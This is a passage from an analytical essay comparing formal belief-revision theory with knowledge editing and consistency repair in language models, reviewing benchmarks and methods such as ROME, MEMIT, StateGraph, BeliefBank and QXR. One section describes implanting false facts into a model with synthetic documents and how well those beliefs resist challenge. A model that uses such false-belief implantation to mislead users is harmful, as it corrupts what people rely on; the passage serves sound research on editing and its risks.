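- q: Carlos is younger than Wyatt.

The agent already believes q and now learns p. Its rule derives ¬p from p and q together, but nothing from q alone. So {p, q} is a kernel for ¬p, and the contraction may remove either sentence. If the agent trusts its record of ages more than the new report, it deletes p, and Success fails. A classical reasoner with the same rule would derive ¬p from q alone. Its only kernel would be {q}, so it would delete q and keep p.

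Removing beliefs before adding the new sentence p would leave a contradiction, as it would for Alechina and colleagues' agent. Success again holds if the agent always prefers p, unless p alone yields ¬p. The example also suggests how an edit could hold at first and fail later, when the model combines the new fact with older beliefs and infers its negation.

### Facts that a model can state but not use

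To build the MQuAKE benchmark, Zhong and colleagues took chains of two to four facts from a public database and kept only those in which GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, could recall every fact. They then changed one or more facts in each chain. In one case, they changed the creator of the film *WALL-E* from Andrew Stanton to James Watt and moved Watt's employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The employer of the film's creator should then be headquartered in Beijing, not in Emeryville, where Stanton's employer, Pixar, is.

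The model was asked each multi-hop question in three wordings, and the chain counted as correct if the model got any of them right. The table shows the results for GPT-J. MEMIT extends ROME to make many edits at once, across several layers.

| Method | Edited facts recalled | Chains with every fact recalled | Multi-hop questions right | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
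| Fine-tuning | 46.9% | 26.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

The fall from 40.5% to about 7% exaggerates the damage, because the two figures don't measure the same ability. The original chains are true, so some of their conclusions may appear in the training text, whereas the claim that the creator of *WALL-E* worked for a university in Beijing appears nowhere in it. A fairer control would use unedited facts whose consequences are also absent from the training text.

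After ROME's edits, GPT-J could recall every fact in 84.6% of the chains, but it answered only 19.9% of the questions even when it wrote out its reasoning (last column). Each written step needs a fact that the model can usually state when asked directly. The edits therefore seem partly tied to the prompts used to test them, which counts as a failure on the base view too.

The same gap appears in later tests. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports high recall but much lower multi-hop accuracy, both for weight edits and for new facts placed in the prompt, and reports that the gap is larger in smaller models. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that performance generally falls as the number of intermediate steps rises.

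MQuAKE tests only some kinds of consequence. *ChainEdit* (2025), which uses logical rules to extend an edit to related facts, criticizes MQuAKE for mainly joining simple facts into chains. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced a broader benchmark, RippleEdits. It tests whether an edit carries over to other names for its subject, to facts that follow by a logical rule, and to two-hop questions in which the edited fact comes either first or second. It also tests whether other facts about the subject stay unchanged.

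*SUIT* (2025) gives scores for 100 such edits. AlphaEdit scored 1.000 on other names for the subject, but only 0.210 on facts that follow by a rule. On two-hop questions, it scored 0.482 when the edited fact came first and 0.000 when it came second. The method *SUIT* proposes did about as well, scoring 0.257 on facts that follow by a rule and 0.000 on two-hop questions where the edited fact came second.

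These scores should be compared with care, because RippleEdits counts only edits that pass an initial check. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), between 18 and 99 edits out of 100 passed, depending on the model and method. Two methods with similar scores may therefore have been scored on different questions.

Shi's experiments with layers suggest that the zero may occur because a model that first has to work out who the subject of the edit is does so only after the edited layers. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) reports that repeating a ROME edit in several layers of GPT-J raised two-hop accuracy by at least 15.5 percentage points, but also changed some facts that should have stayed the same. A network may need several copies of a fact to use it in every inference, whereas a belief base needs only one.

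Hase and colleagues studied consequences that are only probable. They trained a small model (83 million parameters) on sentences about an invented world where a person's place of study makes some occupations more likely than others. They then edited single facts and compared the model with an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which gives each sentence a probability and updates it on new evidence. The model always gave the edited fact correctly. But when a related answer, such as the occupation, should also have changed, the model's accuracy on it fell from 97% to 1%.

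This is a failure by Bayesian standards but not by AGM's, because a new place of study doesn't contradict an old occupation, so an AGM believer may keep the occupation. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the model. Hase and colleagues' formula has the ideal reasoner work out a person's occupation from the place of study alone, although the training text also states occupations outright. The ideal reasoner treats the occupation as a derived belief, while the model had probably stored it.

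### How deeply a model can believe a false fact

Stability and use can come apart. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested both by trying to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false facts, one at a time. The facts ranged from plausible news to obvious absurdities, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared three methods:

- Prompting: standing instructions at the start of the conversation assert the fact. Another model wrote 20 versions, and Slocum and colleagues used the most effective one.
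- Weight editing: AlphaEdit changes the weights to fit a list of short statements.
- Synthetic documents: the model trains on 40,000 invented documents that support the fact, such as news articles and textbook passages, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test whether the model used this false fact, Slocum and colleagues asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. None of these tasks mentions the false fact, but the answers of a model that believes it should reflect it. Another model judged whether each reply fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out unclear replies.

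To test stability, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a text that assumed the false fact, and had it hold a four-turn debate with another model that pointed out contradictions.

| Method | Use in related tasks | Stability under challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Strong, except for absurd facts | Weak |
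| Weight editing | Weak | Weak |
| Synthetic documents | Strong, except for absurd facts | Strong, except for some absurd facts |

A model can use a fact from its prompt without retaining it. This fits the earlier evidence that models reason better from facts in the prompt than from facts in the weights. Prompting is also the method closest to base expansion, since it adds a text and leaves the model to infer what follows.

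AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage because Slocum and colleagues had to break a several-paragraph description into single statements for it. But giving it more rewordings of each statement did not reliably help.

The false belief usually appeared after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 synthetic documents, or about one to five million tokens. With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, replacing varied documents with paraphrases of one description had little effect on the model's answers to direct questions but greatly reduced its use of the belief. A developer who tested only recall would not notice this reduction.

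The documents come from a description that includes some implications of the false fact, so training probably stores some consequences directly. The model seems to infer others. For instance, a model trained to believe the inverse cube law changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

The edits also survived extra thinking. When Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, letting it think for up to 1,200 tokens before it answered made almost no difference. The model therefore rarely behaved like the agent that combines p with an older belief and then deletes p. Models that settled on a view early in their reasoning seldom reversed it, so they may not have looked for a contradiction.

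Absurd facts contradict much more of what a model knows, and the model's new beliefs in them were brittle. A model that used an inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems could still identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text containing it, so the older belief had apparently survived. By the standard of base revision, this edit failed even though the model could state and use the new law.

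Resistance to challenge is useful to a developer who has trained a correction into a model, but it is not always rational. Slocum and colleagues correctly told the model that its recent training contained something false. A believer who treated that as good evidence would have become less confident in what it had recently learned.

### Supplying the consequences

If models often fail to draw the consequences of an edit, a developer can work them out and add them too. To do this, one has to decide which old beliefs to reason from. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EvEdit*, call these beliefs the deduction anchor. Everything that follows from the anchor and the edit together is the editing boundary. With E for the edit and A for the anchor, their definition has two parts:

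K_D = {r ∈ K : ¬r ∈ Cn(A ∪ E)}

K′ = Cn((K ∖ K_D) ∪ E)

The developer first deletes every old belief that the anchor A and the edit E refute, then adds E and takes the deductive closure, Cn, of the result. In practice, a language model that reads A and E in its prompt replaces Cn.

Suppose the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Tokyo, and the old beliefs include "The Eiffel Tower is in France" and "Tokyo is in Japan". With an empty anchor, the edit refutes neither belief by itself, so both stay, and together they contradict the edit. If the anchor contains both, it contradicts the edit from the start. The developer has to choose between the two beliefs, just as an AGM believer chooses among remainders. Liu and colleagues propose describing the event behind each edit, because a report that workers dismantled the tower and shipped it to Japan makes the choice clear.

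They also assume that the model's knowledge K is deductively closed, which they admit is only roughly true. This assumption causes a further problem. Suppose the anchor contains only "Tokyo is in Japan", which seems right, and let s be any sentence that the anchor and the edit leave open, such as "It rained in Lyon yesterday". Since K contains "The tower is in France", it also contains both "The tower is in France or s" and "The tower is in France or not s". The anchor and the edit refute neither, so both survive, and together they imply that the tower is in France.

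The new belief set is then contradictory. Liu and colleagues add a condition that rules out such results, but on a closed set only an anchor that settles every open question can meet that condition. On a base that contains just the two original sentences, the definition works as intended. It deletes the sentence about France, and the new base implies that the tower is in Japan.

Self-Edit has the model write questions about the event and answer them with the event's description in the prompt. It then trains the model to recite the edit before each answer, which puts the premise in context, where models reason best. On questions related to a single edit, an automatic score for agreement with the edit rose from 0.347 to 0.523 in Llama 2 7B, while after editing with ROME it was 0.344. Keeping the description in the prompt instead scored 0.739, but this fell to 0.495 when the prompt held 59 descriptions,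 while Self-Edit still scored 0.523 with that many edits. The model remained poor at recognising questions that the event does not settle.

*Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability* (Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that aims at closure more directly. For each new fact, the method prompts the model to write statements that follow from it, discards any that contradict it, and trains the model on the fact and the remaining statements. In belief-base terms, this training turns derived beliefs into stored ones.

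The tests used Llama 2 7B and multi-hop questions from MQuAKE. The table also includes MeLLo, a method by Zhong and colleagues that stores the edits in an external memory, which the model consults step by step.

| Method | 10 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the edits | 0.7% | 6.7% | 4.1% |
| MEMIT | 11.1% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| MeLLo | 15.3% | 12.1% | 11.4% |
| Deductive Closure Training | 30.0% | 18.9% | 15.4% |

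Accuracy depends on which kind of consequence the model is trained on. With ten edits, accuracy was 20.0% after training on statements that follow from the new fact alone, and 41.7% when the model first recalled related facts and combined them with the new one. These figures are rough because each edit has only three test questions. The difference is expected, since the interesting consequences of p usually follow from B ∪ {p} and not from p alone.

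The method also reduced the reversal curse. After training on sentences that name a celebrity's parent, the model named that parent's child 48.3% of the time, up from 2.2% with ordinary fine-tuning. Its accuracy at naming the celebrity's parent fell from 95.3% to 87.9%. Akyürek and colleagues generated only one layer of implications, so even if training worked perfectly, the model would store only part of what Closure requires.

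### Clearing out old consequences

Adopting a new fact requires removing any old consequences that have lost their support, as well as adding new ones. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for the external memory of an AI agent. Suppose the memory records that a user is free on Friday afternoon and therefore that a review at 3 p.m. is feasible. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon. This contradicts the first entry but not the second, so a system that corrects only contradicted entries may still book the review.

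The StateGraph system looks for pairs of entries where one may support the other. For each pair, it uses a language model to check whether the second entry would still hold without the first. If it would not, StateGraph records a strict dependency. When an entry fails, the system follows these links and withdraws each dependent entry unless it has other support. It marks entries with a weaker link to the failed one as uncertain.

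StateGraph gives the expected results for both family bases, as does one version of Alechina and colleagues' rule-based agent. That agent recorded its derivations as it made them, but StateGraph has to reconstruct the links from conversations.

On a benchmark of 50 cases that Wang, Zhao and colleagues wrote, StateGraph's candidate dependencies included only 62.5% of the true ones. It still identified the entries to withdraw fairly well, scoring 79.5 out of 100 overall on a measure that penalises both missed and needless withdrawals. CUPMem, the best existing memory system they tested, scored 64.3. When the affected entry was at least three steps from the change, StateGraph scored 75.1 and CUPMem scored 49.1.

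Without propagation along the links, the score for these distant entries fell to 17.9. Without the check for independent support, StateGraph wrongly withdrew 21.0% of entries, up from 5.2%.

The evidence is still limited, with only 10 to 15 cases at each distance and no significance tests. The same language model both proposes and checks the links, so it may repeat its own mistakes. StateGraph mainly flags which conclusions to distrust, and the agent still has to work out what to believe instead.

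### Does storing consequences make the next edit harder?

The question of when a new fact has been adopted hardly arises in AGM, because a belief set already contains everything that follows from it. In a belief base, each stored consequence is another sentence that a later edit may have to remove.

Suppose a developer changes Wyatt's birthplace to Turin and also trains the model on "Wyatt was born in Italy" and "Wyatt was born in Piedmont". If the birthplace later changes to Porto, the new fact conflicts with three stored sentences instead of one. If the developer retracts Turin without replacing it, the other two sentences stay in the base because nothing contradicts them, even though their only support is gone. Original training text can cause the same redundancy, but here the developer added it deliberately.

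Akyürek and colleagues did not edit the same fact twice, so their results don't show how large the problem is. The closest evidence comes from external memories. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues switched off propagation in StateGraph, 51% of the strictly dependent entries that had lost all their support remained in force, compared with 7.6% in the full system.

For facts in the weights, the evidence is less direct. Slocum and colleagues found that a false fact was easier to implant if the unedited model already gave it a fairly high probability, and this explained roughly 60% of the variation in success on most measures. Training on thousands of documents about Turin presumably makes Porto less probable, so the next edit should be harder. It can still succeed, because synthetic documents also worked for many facts that contradicted the original training data. But each implanted fact took about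 20 million tokens of invented text, which cost between $16 and $80 to generate, and a developer might have to pay this again for every change.

A developer can keep a list of the stored consequences they add, which is an advantage over those in the original training text. If each generated sentence is linked to the edit it came from, the developer can make the next edit by training on replacements for all the sentences at once, and StateGraph would not need to infer the links.

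A direct test would change the same fact twice. It would first train one group of models only on the statement that Wyatt was born in Turin, and a second group on that statement and its consequences, such as that he was born in Italy. It would then train both groups only on the statement that he was born in Porto. If storing consequences makes later edits harder, the second group's answers should place his birth in Italy more often than the first group's. Training a third group on the consequences of both edits would show whether the extra training corrects these answers or whether the developer also has to remove the old sentences.

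## What can consistency require of a model that already contradicts itself?

Hase and colleagues describe the usual aim of model editing as updating what a model knows while keeping that knowledge logically consistent. An edit cannot preserve consistency in a model that already contradicts itself. AGM's Consistency postulate requires the revised beliefs to be consistent whenever the new sentence is, even if the earlier beliefs were not. To satisfy it, a developer who corrects the name of Wyatt's father would also have to resolve every other contradiction in the model.

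An inconsistent belief base still contains some sentences and not others. Oveisi, Delgrande and colleagues (2017) note that many authors consider bases more tolerant of inconsistency than belief sets. This is true of what a base can represent, but if the consequence operator is classical, operations for changing a base tolerate contradictions no better than those for changing a belief set.

### One contradiction affects every edit

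One example is the base {h, f, s, ¬s}, where h is "Camila's husband is Xavier", f is "Wyatt's father is Xavier" and s is "Sydney is the capital of Australia". Cn includes the family rule that h and f together imply c, "Wyatt is Camila's child".

Suppose a developer wants to contract this base by f. Deleting f leaves {h, s, ¬s}. In classical logic s and ¬s together imply every sentence, so this set still implies f, and Success fails. The developer must also delete s or ¬s. The table shows the same problem for two other sentences, where q is "The moon is made of cheese".

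| Contraction by | Kernels | Remainders |
|---|---|---|
| f | {f}, {s, ¬s} | {h, s}, {h, ¬s} |
| c | {h, f}, {s, ¬s} | {h, s}, {h, ¬s}, {f, s}, {f, ¬s} |
| q | {s, ¬s} | {h, f, s}, {h, f, ¬s} |

The base contains nothing about the moon, yet giving up q requires a decision about Australia. Contracting by any sentence that is not a logical truth must leave a consistent base, because an inconsistent one would still imply the sentence. The success postulate for contraction therefore requires removing every inconsistency, even without a separate consistency postulate. The same requirement applies to revision by p, since both internal and external revision contract by ¬p.

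The postulates against needless loss don't prevent this. Suppose the contraction by f leaves {h, ¬s}. Putting s back would make the set imply everything, including f, so Relevance and Core-retainment both allow the removal of s. Under these postulates, each half of a contradiction counts as relevant to every subject.

To meet this demand, a single edit to a language model would have to resolve all the conflicts already in it. Calderon and colleagues' figures imply that GPT-5 without thinking gives conflicting answers on at least 9% (about 180) of roughly 2,000 stored facts.

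Unlearning has the same problem. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so a method that leaves one contradiction anywhere in the model has removed nothing. Wu and colleagues' definition of deep unlearning avoids this result only because its rules derive family relationships from other family relationships, which means a contradiction about Australia can't imply anything about Wyatt.

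### Consolidation

Consolidation makes an inconsistent base consistent by removing some of its elements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson introduced the operation in 1991, and a plausible way to carry it out is to contract by a contradiction, written ⊥:

B! = B ÷ ⊥

The base {h, f, ¬c, s, ¬s} has two kernels for ⊥, {h, f, ¬c} and {s, ¬s}. Removing one sentence from each gives six remainders. A developer who trusts f less than h and ¬c, and who knows that the capital is Canberra, removes f and s, which leaves {h, ¬c, ¬s}. Another developer, who is sure about Australia but can't rank the three family sentences, can select all three remainders that contain ¬s. These remainders share only ¬s, so this developer suspends judgement about all three family sentences.

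Consolidation still requires full consistency, but the developer can repair the base once, as a separate step, and later edits then only have to resolve the conflicts that each new sentence causes. However, somebody must settle every contradiction, including those on subjects the developer knows nothing about. Logic can't determine which sentences to keep, because a base containing the sentence that Sydney is the capital is as consistent as one containing its negation.

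Consolidation can also follow an edit. In Hansson's semi-revision, the believer adds the new sentence and then consolidates:

B ? p = (B + p)!

Semi-revision gives the new sentence no special protection. If a believer with {h, f} hears ¬c, consolidation may remove ¬c and keep both old beliefs. That suits someone who has heard a doubtful report, but a developer correcting a model wants the correction to stay. Semi-revision also doesn't work on belief sets, because all inconsistent belief sets are identical.

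A developer can protect the correction with an incision function that removes only old beliefs. Wassermann uses a similar function in *Local Diagnosis* to find faults in electronic circuits. The base contains a description of the circuit, an observation of what it does, and an assumption for each component that it works. If these conflict, her function removes only assumptions, provided that every kernel contains at least one. The developer can treat the old beliefs as the assumptions and the correction as the observation. If the correction is consistent, every kernel that contains it also contains an old belief, so the function can remove the old belief and keep the correction. This restores Success, but the repair still covers the whole base.

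### Repairing only the relevant part

Wassermann and Hansson note that an agent uses only a small part of its beliefs at a time, and propose that a change should affect only the relevant part. To find that part, they take the kernels for the sentence in question and for its negation, and leave out any that are inconsistent. The union of the remaining kernels is the sentence's compartment. A sentence follows locally if it follows from its compartment.

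In {h, f, s, ¬s}, the kernels for c are {h, f} and {s, ¬s}, and the only kernel for ¬c is {s, ¬s}. Since {s, ¬s} is inconsistent, it is excluded in both cases. The compartment of c is therefore {h, f}, and a local contraction by c removes h or f but leaves the sentences about Australia in place.

Revision works in a similar way. The developer adds ¬c, finds its compartment, {h, f, ¬c}, and consolidates only that compartment. If f is its least trusted member, the result is {h, ¬c, s, ¬s}. The edit has succeeded, but the contradiction about Australia remains.

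Local change can leave contradictions much closer to the edit. Suppose the base is {h, ¬h, f}, which contradicts itself about Camila's husband. The compartment of c is still {h, f}, because ¬h belongs to no consistent kernel for c or ¬c. If the developer contracts by c and removes f, the model no longer implies c locally, but h and ¬h both stay, even though h is a premise the developer had to consider.

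A broader definition of relevance would catch this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Rohit Parikh's proposal to divide the basic sentences of the language into groups, so that all the beliefs can be expressed without mixing groups. Every belief set has a unique finest division of this kind. The division protects nothing in an inconsistent belief set, which contains every sentence, but one can apply the same idea directly to the sentences of a base. The family rule puts h, f and c in one group, and s is in another. A developer who edits any family fact would then repair the whole family group, including the conflict between h and ¬h, and leave the Australia group unchanged.

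But the groups may become very large. Rules about birthplaces connect people with cities, and rules about geography connect cities with countries. In a model with many such rules, nearly everything could end up in one group, and the repair would be global again.

Finding a compartment exactly requires finding kernels, which can take a lot of computation. Wassermann describes a method that takes less, for bases with known links between their basic sentences. It starts from the sentences in the input and follows the links outwards until there are none left or time runs out. In an example with eleven circuit components, the method retrieved three, including the two that could be at fault. An AI agent could search its memory in the same way, using the links that StateGraph records between entries. But a search that stops early may miss part of a conflict, and the edit would then leave that conflict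 in place.

### Logics in which contradictions do not spread

Another option is to use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply every statement. Wassermann's thesis, *Resource bounded belief revision*, lists paraconsistency among the goals for a theory of realistic agents, along with tractability and minimal change.

In Schaerf and Cadoli's logics, only basic sentences outside the chosen set S can be both true and false. Let S contain h, f and c but not s. Then s and ¬s can both be true while c is false, so they no longer imply c. The only kernel for c in {h, f, s, ¬s} is {h, f}, so a contraction by c can leave s and ¬s, the sentences about Australia, in place.

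The developer requires consistency within S. If the base also contains ¬h, the contradiction still implies everything because h is in S, so a contraction by c has to repair it. Paraconsistent revision can therefore catch the nearby conflict that local change misses. But the developer must choose S, and the logic gives no rule for doing so.

The logic also blocks ordinary inferences outside S. Suppose a consistent base contains "The capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is not Sydney". A classical reasoner infers that the capital is Canberra. If "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is outside S, this inference fails, because the logic allows that sentence to be both true and false. Local change keeps the inference, since the two premises form a consistent kernel for the conclusion.

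In a paraconsistent logic, one might weaken Consistency to require only that the edited base does not imply every sentence. An edit could then satisfy Consistency by adding "Wyatt's father is Carlos" to a base that contains its negation, without removing anything. It would also satisfy Success, since the new sentence is in the base. But the model might still deny that Carlos is the father, so a developer who uses such a logic must also require that the negation no longer follows from the base.

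### No new contradictions

A weaker rule requires only that an edit introduce no new contradictions. For a belief base, this means that every minimal inconsistent subset of the new base must also be a subset of the old base.

What the rule demands follows in three steps:

1. Deleting sentences can't create a contradiction, so any new one must contain the added sentence p.
2. If p and a set X of old beliefs form a minimal contradiction, then X is consistent and implies ¬p.
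3. The developer must therefore break every consistent kernel for ¬p, and can ignore kernels that are contradictions themselves.

For the base {h, f, s, ¬s} and the new sentence ¬c, the only kernel to break is {h, f}. The rule therefore requires the same removal as local change, but it does not need a theory of relevance.

The rule is too weak when the base already contains both the new sentence and one that contradicts it. Suppose a base contains "Wyatt's father is Xavier" and "Wyatt's father is Carlos", and the logic allows only one father. A developer edits the model to say Carlos. Because that sentence is already stored, doing nothing satisfies both the rule and Success, even though the model will go on giving both names. Local change would repair the conflict, because both sentences are in the compartment.

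The developer can add a second condition, that the new sentence, p, must not be part of any contradiction after the edit. If the edit only adds p and deletes old beliefs, this condition is enough by itself, since any new contradiction would contain p. But an edit to a model's weights may also change answers on other subjects and create contradictions that don't involve p. A test on a model therefore needs both conditions.

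To apply them, a developer would put the same questions to the model before and after the edit, then check whether its answers conflict in new ways and whether any conflict involves the edited fact. A count of conflicts alone could miss an edit that removes one and adds another. A model's answers also vary from one run to the next, so the developer should ask the unedited model twice to see how many conflicts appear by chance.

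The two conditions never require a developer to settle an unrelated dispute, but they also never reduce the number of old contradictions elsewhere. A model that starts with 180 conflicts could still have nearly all of them after a thousand successful edits.

### Repairing a model's answers with a solver

Some researchers have tried to remove contradictions across a set of a model's answers without changing its weights. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) stored a model's answers in an external memory and used a constraint solver to correct them.

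The model, Macaw, answered yes or no to simple statements about 85 animals and plants, such as "A poodle is a dog", and gave a confidence for each answer. The researchers supplied 2,612 weighted constraints. Most were implications, such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail", and the rest ruled out membership in two given categories at once, such as bird and fish.

The solver assigns true or false to every statement so as to minimise a total penalty:

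λ × (weights of the answers it changes) + (weights of the constraints it violates)

The factor λ sets how much weight the model's own answers get relative to the constraints. Finding the truth values that best satisfy both is a weighted MaxSAT problem. For example, the model's answers included both that a pine is a plant and that it is a vertebrate, which violates a constraint. Denying that a pine is a plant would have conflicted with other answers, such as that a pine is a tree, so the solver changed the answer about vertebrates.

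After all the questions, the solver had raised consistency, the share of applicable constraints that the answers satisfied, from 72.5% to 96.0%. Accuracy, measured by F1, rose from 69.3 to 85.8. Reminding the model of relevant earlier answers before each new question raised accuracy to 79.5 without the solver and to 86.6 with it.

The gain in accuracy does not show that consistency by itself leads to truth. The researchers took the constraints from existing databases of general knowledge and filtered the implications by hand, so the solver added information the model may have lacked. They also labelled some facts by hand and derived the other labels using the same kinds of constraints, which made answers that fit the constraints more likely to match the labels.

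The solver also changed some correct answers to wrong ones. Macaw correctly denied that a rat is a cat, but it also said that rats catch mice and have tails. Several weak constraints linked these properties to cats, and together they outweighed the correct answer.

### How weighted repair differs from consolidation

Like consolidation, the solver considers the whole collection of beliefs and gives up those whose loss carries the smallest total penalty. It changes a belief to its opposite, whereas consolidation only drops it. This difference matters little when consolidation keeps a single remainder. If it drops a sentence r, putting r back would produce a contradiction, so the remainder implies ¬r. For instance, dropping f from {h, f, ¬c} leaves {h, ¬c}, which implies that Xavier is not Wyatt's father, so the believer denies f just as if a solver had flipped it.

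The two methods differ when there is no good reason to prefer one repair. A believer who can't choose between h and f can drop both and keep ¬c, leaving open which of them is false. BeliefBank's solver has to label each statement true or false, so it can't leave any of them undecided.

The solver and an incision function can also resolve the same conflict differently. Suppose an answer with weight 0.9 conflicts with each of three answers with weight 0.4, and the constraints are too important to violate. Changing the strong answer gives up 0.9 in weight and changing the three weak ones gives up 1.2, so the solver changes the strong answer. An incision function that removes the least trusted sentence from each kernel would remove the three weak ones. Adding up weights is sensible if the three answers are independent evidence, but if they all come from one mistake, the solver counts that mistake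 three times.

Consolidation guarantees a consistent base, while the solver may violate a constraint if obeying it would incur a larger penalty. This flexibility is partly an advantage, because rules such as "dogs have tails" have exceptions.

BeliefBank gives new answers no priority, so it is closer to semi-revision than to revision. A developer's correction would need a large enough weight to survive. In a small test, Kassner and colleagues had a person correct the bad beliefs, about six on average, after the first tenth of the questions. By the end, accuracy and consistency were each two points higher, beyond the direct effect of the corrections, so the corrections also improved other beliefs in the memory. They did not alter Macaw itself, which would still give its old answers if someone bypassed the memory.

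### Where later systems get their constraints

Constraints written by hand cover only the subjects that someone has prepared. ConCoRD (Mitchell et al., 2022) instead uses a model trained to detect whether one statement supports or contradicts another. REFLEX, a 2023 system, prompts the language model itself for statements that bear on an answer, and a solver then resolves conflicts among them.

Comparing statements in pairs misses some contradictions. Any two of h, f and ¬c are compatible, but all three together are not. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, prove that larger sets can also be contradictory even when every pair is consistent. *Benchmarking graph construction by large language models for coherence-driven inference* (2025) sketches a way to add ratings for groups of three claims to a weighted MaxSAT problem,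 but notes that current solvers can't handle the result.

He and colleagues avoid writing down constraints. Their system, QXR, queries a language model to check whether a set of claims is consistent. If it is not, QXR narrows the set to a minimal conflict, deletes one claim in that conflict, and checks the remaining set again. To find the conflict, it splits the claims in two and checks each half. If neither half is contradictory by itself, the conflict must span both, so QXR keeps one half as background while it narrows down the other. Finding a conflict of k claims among N takes a number of queries roughly proportional to k log N.

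In belief revision terms, QXR finds kernels for ⊥ and applies an incision function, so with a perfect judge it would carry out a kernel consolidation. It may still delete more than necessary. For example, if claim 2 conflicts with both claim 1 and claim 3, QXR might delete 1 to resolve the first conflict and then delete 2 to resolve the second, when deleting 2 alone would have been enough. This result satisfies Core-retainment but violates Relevance.

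He and colleagues compared QXR with asking a model directly for the largest consistent subset. Most of their test sets had about 30 claims with known contradictions. In the table, precision is the share of the retained claims that belong in the correct result, and recall is the share of the correct result that the method retained.

| Model | Claims from | Direct: precision | Direct: recall | QXR: precision | QXR: recall |
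|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | VitaminC | 0.997 | 0.617 | 0.975 | 0.957 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | VitaminC | 0.654 | 0.574 | 0.985 | 0.968 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | FEVER | 0.995 | 0.984 | 0.971 | 0.958 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | RAMDocs | 0.962 | 0.814 | 0.887 | 0.854 |

On VitaminC, where contradictory claims differ only in small details, both models discarded about 40% of the good claims when asked directly. They often detected an inconsistency without locating it, and deleted too much. QXR nearly eliminated this loss. But on FEVER, where the conflicts are often simpler, Opus 4.6 did slightly better without QXR. On RAMDocs, a collection of conflicting search results, QXR raised Sonnet 4.5's recall but lowered its precision.

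These claims came from documents, not from the models' own beliefs. Applying the method to a language model would require collecting that model's answers first, and the model judging their consistency might make the same errors it was supposed to find. He and colleagues also warn that automatic deletion can suppress correct minority evidence, since a consistent set of claims may be false.

A repair can revise a claim without deleting or reversing it. In *From Errors to Proofs* (2026), a language model translates a puzzle into formal constraints, and a solver returns a minimal set of constraints that can't all hold. The model may correct one of them, remove it, or conclude that the puzzle itself has no solution and change nothing. Correcting a constraint resembles pseudo-contraction, which can replace a sentence with a weaker one, although the corrected constraint need not follow from the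 original.

*Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* compares two methods for resolving contradictions in a model's judgements about how things are related. The first, a form of consolidation, drops judgements until no contradiction remains. Finding the smallest set to drop is NP-complete, so this method may drop more than it has to. The second starts with a consistent arrangement and adjusts it to fit the judgements as closely as possible, which makes it more similar to BeliefBank.

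### Revising beliefs in a prompt

A model might also keep its beliefs consistent by reasoning about new information as it arrives. *AGM-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark, tests whether seven language models do this in 2,400 synthetic scenarios. It covers the requirements of Success, Consistency, Inclusion, Vacuity and Extensionality, and adds Preservation, which protects unrelated beliefs.

All seven models satisfied Success and Consistency at high rates but systematically violated Inclusion and Preservation. They accepted the new information and avoided contradicting it, but they also changed beliefs that it gave them no reason to change. A model can therefore score high on Success and Consistency while losing much of its knowledge, like the believer who keeps only the new sentence and its consequences. *Belief Revision: The Adaptability of Large Language Models Reasoning* (Wilie et al., 2024) reports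 a related trade-off among about 30 earlier models. Models that were good at changing a conclusion when necessary often did worse when no change was necessary.

*AGM-Bench* also tests repeated revision with four postulates by Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl. Under one of them, if a later report implies an earlier one, the earlier one should make no difference. Since Lyon is in France, someone who learns that Wyatt was born in France and then that he was born in Lyon should end up with the same beliefs as someone who learns only the second fact. Under repeated revision, the models kept information they should have given up and lost beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better on single revisions but deteriorated faster as revisions continued.

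The benchmark tests beliefs that a model reads in a prompt and changes no weights, so these results can't show whether a knowledge edit preserves unrelated facts or what happens to contradictions left by training. But the same format could test how far a contradiction spreads. A researcher could add two conflicting statements about Australia to a scenario about Camila's family, then give the model a new fact about Wyatt. If the model's other beliefs about the family change more than they do without the conflicting statements, the contradiction has affected an unrelated revision. If the model revises its beliefs about the family correctly and keeps both statements about Australia, the change was local.
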